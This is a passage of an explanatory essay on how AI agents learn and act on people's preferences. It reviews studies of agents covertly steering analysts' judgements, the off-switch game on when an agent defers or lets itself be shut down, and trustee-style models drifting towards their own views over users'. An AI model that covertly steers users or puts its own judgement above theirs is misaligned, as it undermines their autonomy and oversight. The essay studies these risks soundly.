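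Asking the analysts would not have revealed the agent's influence. When they explained their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced these analysts about as much as it had the others.

The trial's bearing on preferences is less clear. Choosing a statistical method is not a matter of taste, although Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes such decisions as depending on the experience and values of the person making them. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* objects that an analyst who follows a sound argument has not given up any independence. That is fair for each analyst considered individually, but the argument they followed depended on a coin flip, and most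 would have defended the other option if the coin had landed the other way. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along.

The agents also had hidden instructions to take a side, so an ordinary agent may have less influence. The trial was small and covered a single task, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Neither limitation is likely to account for a 72-point gap.

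An agent's suggestion may even hide that a person has no view. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say "I don't know". Deliberately wrong AI suggestions made people much less likely to give that answer and nearly doubled their confidence. These questions had correct answers, so the result may not carry over to tastes. If it does, and an agent offers Ruth a suggestion with each question, she will rarely say that she has no preference.

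### Approving an agent you helped to make

Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, had 12 people in the UK correct agents that represented their preferences about energy use at home. A language model first wrote a description of each person from a survey. The person then spent about an hour correcting the description and testing the agent. Afterwards, the person and the agent separately answered questions about five situations, such as when to charge an electric car and whether power cuts would be acceptable.

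Most participants came to feel that their agent represented them well, and some felt that it expressed their preferences better than they could. But when participants and agents answered separately, their answers agreed only some of the time. The agents' answers were more decisive and more abstract than the people's, and much more similar to one another. Fell concludes that taking part can act as an "overtrust engine" that builds trust while hiding errors.

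Few people have settled views on home energy. One participant said, "I cannot get my head around energy tariffs." If someone in that position reads a confident description of their attitudes, they may recognise those attitudes or adopt them on the spot, and they could sincerely approve the description in either case.

The study gives good reason not to treat approval as a measure of accuracy, but it doesn't show that the agents changed anyone's preferences. If people had fully adopted their agents' views, the two sets of answers should have agreed more closely. The study had 12 participants and no comparison group, so we also can't tell how much of the trust came from helping to design the agent. People might have trusted a well-written description just as much without working on it.

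### Teaching people how to answer

An agent's predictions can also improve because people learn to answer in ways that fit the agent's assumptions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of behaviours, and an algorithm infers their goals from their answers. This inference relies on an assumption about how people decide which behaviour is better.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to get people to express preferences in the way a preference model assumes they do. Participants compared short clips of a vehicle that lost one point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching a goal.

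Suppose the goal is ten moves away. In one clip, the vehicle drives three moves away from the goal and collects two coins. In the other, it drives three moves straight towards the goal.

| | Points during the clip | Best possible total afterwards | Points lost through bad decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives away, two coins | −1 | 36 | 4 |
| Drives towards the goal | −3 | 40 | 0 |

Two people who both want a high final score may prefer different clips. Someone who judges clips by the points collected prefers the first, while someone who judges them by the quality of the driving prefers the second. An algorithm that assumes the wrong method of judging will draw the wrong conclusion about what they want.

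The researchers tried three ways of changing the method people used. Showing them the relevant numbers and training them to follow a particular method both worked well. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in only some settings. Training did not always carry over to a new task, possibly because it tired people out.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not try to change what people wanted, and they kept the points in the game the same throughout, so their experiments show that people's answers can change even when their underlying goal does not. Such a change is useful if it helps an agent understand Ruth. But if she learns during the intake to compare books the way her agent expects, the agent will get better at predicting her answers in that format, and perhaps no better at predicting what she chooses when browsing in a shop.

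### Telling learning from steering

Researchers could ask Ruth to choose again a month later, without the agent. If she was only being agreeable, she should return to her earlier choices or become inconsistent. If she still prefers the modern translation, the change has lasted, but that doesn't show whether it came from her or the agent, because people can keep a view they picked up from an agent as long as one they reached themselves.

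Random assignment can show whether the agent caused the change. Half the participants could answer questions about plot before questions about length, and the other half could answer them in the opposite order. Both groups would give the agent the same information, so if they end up with different preferences, the order helped create those preferences. Researchers could also randomise which book the agent favours, as in the analysts' trial, or which book it uses as its first example.

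This method requires a fair number of people. With 100 in each group and a single pair of books that divides opinion evenly, chance produces a gap of about 14 percentage points or more one time in twenty. Using many pairs would make such chance gaps smaller. Ruth can be in only one group, so the method can show that an agent steers people on average but not whether it steered her.

A third group could learn about the books without the agent, for instance by reading the first chapter of each. If people who talked to the agent make similar choices to people who read the chapters, the agent probably helped them learn what they would have found out anyway. The results would then differ depending on what had happened:

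| What happened in the chat | A month later, without the agent | Groups whose agents favoured different books | Compared with people who read the chapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People learned about the books | Same choices | Similar choices | Similar choices |
| People went along with the agent | Many switch back | Different at first, then similar | Different at first |
| People adopted the agent's view | Same choices | Still different | At least one group differs |

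Real results would be a mixture, and the comparison with independent readers is only as reliable as the information those readers receive. A publisher's blurb would steer people too. A first chapter is fairer, but it favours books that start quickly, and Ruth may need to read a hundred pages of the Russian novel before she can tell whether she likes it.

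## How an agent should act on what it cannot know

Even after a good intake, Ruth's agent has to act while some of her preferences are unknown, unranked or not yet formed. It can often limit the harm from its mistakes even when it can't make fewer of them. How best to do this depends on whether Ruth knows something the agent doesn't or there is nothing for either of them to know.

### Handing the decision back

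Suppose the agent finds a non-refundable ticket to a talk by Ruth's favourite author. The ticket is worth 10 to her if she is free that evening and −20 if she isn't, and the agent puts the chance that she is free at 60%.

| What the agent does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the ticket | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) | −2 |
| Does nothing | | 0 |
| Asks Ruth, who knows | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

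Asking is worth more because Ruth stops the purchase in exactly the cases where it would hurt her. The agent still can't predict her evenings any better, but its ignorance no longer makes her worse off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same calculation of a question's value to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to allow or stop it. The paper proves that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

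People don't always decide correctly. If Ruth misreads her calendar and gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e.

At an error rate of 10% this is 4.6, and at 20% it is 3.2. If she is wrong more than three times in seven, the agent should leave the ticket alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use a model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The person allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means more mistakes. If β is 10, Ruth turns down 27% of the tickets she could have used but accepts only 12% of the ones she couldn't, and asking is worth about 3.4.

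The more confident the agent is, the more reliable Ruth has to be for asking to be worthwhile. If the agent were 90% sure that she was free, buying without asking would be worth 7. Asking would be worth 9 − 11e, which is less than 7 if she gives the wrong answer more than 18% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the extreme example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has reliable information about what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

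Asking also takes up Ruth's time. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) show that when communication carries a penalty, an agent that is certain of a person's preferences never asks, even if the person would always answer correctly. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which an agent received 30 noisy comparisons from a simulated person, then had to act, do nothing or defer. Agents that kept only a single best estimate of the person's utilities never deferred, while agents that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. An agent that reduces Ruth's intake to a single ranking therefore discards the information it needs to decide when to consult her.

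Making an agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants is not a solution. In a further simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots with this excess uncertainty were more willing to defer but produced less value, and the loss grew with the number of actions they had to choose between.

The agent cannot do this calculation if Ruth has no preference, because swapping the thriller A for the Russian novel B then has no single value to her. Asking her cannot reveal a value that does not exist. She may still pick a book when the agent asks, but unlike her calendar, her pick does not prevent a mistake.

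Benavoli and colleagues examine a similar case in which the person has several competing utilities. Deferring is then clearly better than acting only if it is better on all of them. Otherwise, their agent can't rank its own options either. The agent may still have a reason to ask, because Ruth might like to choose for herself, but that benefit needs a separate estimate.

### Advisors, coaches and delegates

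Handing a decision back helps only if people improve on what the agent would have done, and players of the negotiation game in *Choose Your Agent* mostly didn't. The 243 participants traded chips in groups of three and played one game with each of three kinds of help. An advisor suggested moves, a coach commented on moves that players had drafted, and a delegate moved for them. Gemini 2.5 Flash powered all three, and players could ignore it on any turn.

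| AI available | Players who would choose it again | Change in the group's share of possible gains | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | +0.6 points | 0.89 |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 points | 0.51 |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 points | 0.033 |

The remaining 21% wanted no AI at all. The changes are relative to groups without AI, which achieved about 54% of the possible gains.

Players often overrode good suggestions. They changed 29% of the offers they requested from the advisor, and about half of these changes made the trade smaller. Only 31% changed an offer after hearing from the coach. One player who liked the advisor said, "I also like that I still have full control."

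The delegate's advantage is less certain than it looks in the table. After correction for testing three kinds of help, its p-value rises to 0.10. The groups without AI also came from an earlier experiment, so players were not randomly assigned to play with or without AI. Players also had little time to consider the model's advice, because each turn lasted 60 seconds and the model took more than 10 seconds to respond.

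Overriding also may not explain the whole difference. Accepted trades that began with the AI were worth nearly as much in advisor games (3.20 points for the two traders together) as in delegate games (3.29). The gap was larger for trades that players proposed without help, which were worth 2.68 points in advisor games and 3.11 in delegate games. Players may have made better offers after seeing the delegates' offers, or the better bargainers may have been more inclined to trade by hand when the alternative was a delegate. *Choose Your Agent* acknowledges both possibilities.

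The experiment's main limitation for an agent like Ruth's is that the researchers assigned the value of every chip. The players had no tastes of their own for the agents to misunderstand, so a player who overrode an agent had no private knowledge to add. When Ruth rejects her agent's suggestion, she may be correcting a mistake about what she wants. The experiment supports letting an agent haggle alone once it knows what she wants, but not letting it decide that for her.

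*Choose Your Agent* suggests a compromise, in which the agent acts on its own but the user has a short period to cancel. In Project Deal, where agents never checked in after trading began, this would have given the participant a chance to mention that he already owned the snowboard. But if Ruth feels she has to inspect every trade before the time runs out, the agent may save her little work.

### When Ruth is out of reach

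Sometimes the agent has to choose before Ruth can reply. Suppose it can take either an experimental novel or a book of short stories, and doesn't know whether she likes experimental writing. The table gives the value of each book to her, with the regret in brackets.

| | She likes experimental writing | She doesn't | Worst regret | Average value if the chance she likes it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
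| Experimental novel | 8 (0) | 2 (3) | 3 | 6.8 |
| Short stories | 6 (2) | 5 (0) | 2 | 5.8 |

An agent that acts on its average estimate chooses the novel. If it follows the *minimax regret* rule instead, it ignores the probabilities and chooses the option with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the stories.

The better rule depends on where the 80% comes from. If Ruth's own remarks support it, minimax regret gives up a point on average to protect her from a disappointment that is fairly unlikely. If the agent knows only that 80% of readers like experimental writing, the novel is the better choice for readers as a group, but the other 20% will be disappointed every time. If the agent has no real basis for any probability, it can't calculate an average it can trust, and minimax regret becomes much more attractive.

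An odd weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option the agent rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose a novel in verse also becomes available, worth 10 to Ruth if she likes experimental writing and 0 if she doesn't. Its worst regret is 5, so the agent rejects it. But adding it raises the worst regret of the stories from 2 to 4, while that of the experimental novel stays at 3, so the agent switches from the stories to the experimental novel.

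Minimax regret also selects an option when Ruth has no ranking. Over her range of weights, the worst regret is 1.45 for A+ (the thriller in larger print) and 1.95 for B, so the rule selects A+. If her range started at 0.2 instead of 0.3, the worst regret for A+ would be 2.3 and the rule would select B. The rule limits regret at any weight in the range, but the ends of that range are hard to measure, and selecting a book does not show that Ruth prefers it.

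### When nothing meets the request

An agent can understand a request perfectly and still find that nothing satisfies it. If Ruth wants a novel under 300 pages, published since 2000 and costing less than $10, and the shop has none, the agent has to give up one of her conditions or return without a book.

*AWARE-US* (Kurmaz, 2026) argues that when nothing meets all of a user's conditions, the agent should relax the one the user cares about least. It tests whether language models can identify that condition from a conversation. The benchmark has just over 120 requests that no car in the catalogue satisfies, each with a simulated buyer whose description implies how much each condition matters. The agent asks about the buyer's requirements, finds that no car meets them all, drops one and recommends a car.

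Kurmaz compared several ways of judging importance. In local weighting, the agent rates each condition as soon as the buyer answers a question about it. In global weighting, it rates them all after reading the whole conversation. The table shows results for a small model, Qwen3-8B, before and after training on the task.

| Method | Dropped the right condition | Recommended the right car |
|---|---|---|
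| Local weighting, untrained | 44% | 36% |
| Local weighting, trained | 52% | 48% |
| Global weighting, untrained | 40% | 28% |
| Global weighting, trained | 56% | 36% |

These percentages seem to come from only 25 test requests, so the improvement from 36% to 48% amounts to three cars. Dropping a condition at random would have been right about a third of the time. The models therefore learned only a little about what the buyers valued.

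An approach that only tried to make the search succeed did much worse. In the hardest version of the task, it always found a car to recommend, but with untrained Qwen3-8B it dropped the right condition 15% of the time and found the right car 5% of the time. Some agents also missed one of the buyer's conditions during the conversation, so they never noticed the conflict and recommended a car without dropping anything, which should have been impossible.

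When no book meets all of Ruth's conditions, the agent should look for the smallest overall loss to her, which depends on how important each missed condition is and how far the book misses it. Suppose she cares most about length and least about the date, and the shop has a 304-page novel from 2010 and a 250-page novel from 1890, both for $8. Relaxing her least important condition would give her the 1890 novel, but she would probably rather read four extra pages. When two compromises look about equally bad, the agent can describe both to her in a single message.

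### Losing out through permitted swaps

Choices between unranked options are harmless one at a time, but if the agent swaps A+ for B and later B for A, Ruth loses the large print. With a longer series of swaps, she could lose much more:

| | Book | Pleasure | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A+ | 8.5 | 3 |
| First swap | B | 4 | 7 |
| Second swap | A duller thriller | 5.8 | 3 |
| Third swap | A thinner Russian novel | 4 | 3.8 |

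Ruth has no ranking between any book in the table and the one before it, but she prefers A+ to the last book at every weight in her range. Someone who knew which pairs she hasn't ranked could offer her the books in this order and keep the difference between A+ and the last book.

Philosophers call this kind of exploitation a money pump. In Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, the victims pay for something they could have kept for free, even though they knew in advance what choices they would face. Philosophers use such cases to argue that the victim's preferences are irrational. The same argument would imply that Ruth ought to rank every pair of books, or that her agent should do it for her.

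The agent can avoid this loss without completing Ruth's ranking if it never takes an option worse than one it has already given up. Once it has given up A+, it refuses A and the duller thriller, and Ruth keeps B. The rule never forces the agent to act against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer A to B. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) uses this rule to argue that incomplete preferences need not lead to dominated choices, which leave someone worse off than another available course of action would have. It also argues that the theorems people usually cite against incomplete preferences do not prove otherwise.

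The rule protects Ruth only if her agents share a list of what they have given up. Otherwise, one agent could swap A+ for B on Monday and another could swap B for A on Tuesday. Each would have followed the rule, but Ruth would be left with A, which she likes less than A+.

It also doesn't tell the agent to pursue gains. Suppose Ruth starts with A, Tom will give her B for it, and a third colleague will then give her A+ for B. An agent that keeps A breaks no rule about past trades, but misses the chance to get her the large print. A more cautious rule has the same problem. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) describes an inertia condition from the economist Truman Bewley, under which a person leaves a default option only for one they prefer. An agent following it wouldn't swap A+ for B, but it also wouldn't make the swap from A to B that would have led to A+.

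The agent can solve this by comparing whole plans. Two swaps leave Ruth with A+, which she prefers to A, so the agent should make the first one. If the second swap falls through, she has B, which is no worse than A. In a real market, the agent rarely knows which offers will come next, so it can't always find such plans.

People still dispute whether incomplete preferences can be made safe in this way, mainly because of Thornley's proposal to use them in AI systems that can be reliably shut down. John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that the gaps in its preferences would make such a system follow dominated strategies. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) offers theorems meant to show that it need not. One comment on the paper objects that, under the proposal, the system's options still narrow as if it had acquired new preferences, except that all the narrowing happens at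 the start. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* accepts that incomplete preferences expose people to money pumps, but considers this less serious than the case against preferences that violate transitivity.

Ruth's case shows this narrowing. After giving up A+, her agent always chooses B over A, so an observer would conclude that she prefers B. That could undermine a design that depends on the gap remaining. It matters much less for a shopping agent, since the rule only excludes books that are worse than one she has already held. The rule, a shared record and some planning are probably enough for shopping.

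### Mirroring a person or judging for them

If Ruth would choose the thriller today but the agent expects her to be happier with the Russian novel by September, the agent has to decide whether to follow her choice or its own prediction. Political theorists distinguish between a *delegate*, who does what constituents would do themselves (a different meaning from the trading delegate above), and a *trustee*, who judges what is best for them. Edmund Burke defended the trustee in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgement to their opinion would be betraying them.

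Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared the two roles in *From Delegates to Trustees*, using older GPT and Claude models and 100 invented American voters. As a delegate, the model predicted how each voter would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how good "yes" and "no" would each be for that voter over different periods, and voted for the option with the higher weighted total. The researchers also asked each model for its own view of every policy.

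On contested policies, such as raising the minimum wage, trustees that gave most weight to the long term moved towards the model's own view. Claude Sonnet's votes matched its own view 57% of the time as a delegate and 72% as a trustee, and GPT-4o's agreement with its own view rose from 63% to 83%. The change varied widely across voters.

| Invented voters | Delegate's agreement with the model's view | Trustee's agreement with the model's view |
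|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 73 points with the delegate and 24 with the trustee, so the trustee treated people as much more alike. An agent that judges what is good for Ruth may similarly recommend the Russian novel to everyone.

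Trustees looked better on topics where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and climate change. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from about 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues conclude that trustees can improve decisions on well-understood issues but risk bias and paternalism on subjective ones.

The evidence for the benefit is weaker than the evidence for the risk. Every model's own view already matched the experts on these topics, so the same drift towards that view could explain both results. The voters were also fictional, so nobody could check whether the delegate predicted them correctly or the trustee served their interests.

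An agent has a better case for acting as a trustee when its judgement rests on facts about the person. If Ruth keeps abandoning prize-winning books, for example, her agent has a reason to doubt that she will enjoy the next one, even if she asked for it. If the agent only thinks that people should read more serious books, it is substituting its taste for hers. It can often avoid choosing between roles by telling her what it has noticed and letting her decide.

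That doesn't work if she has no view and doesn't want to form one. Somebody still has to choose, and a delegate has no preference of hers to follow. Fulay and colleagues argue that an agent should be open with users when it acts as a trustee. Ruth's agent could tell her that it found nothing in her answers that favoured either book and chose the Russian novel on its own judgement, so that she doesn't think the choice reflects her taste.
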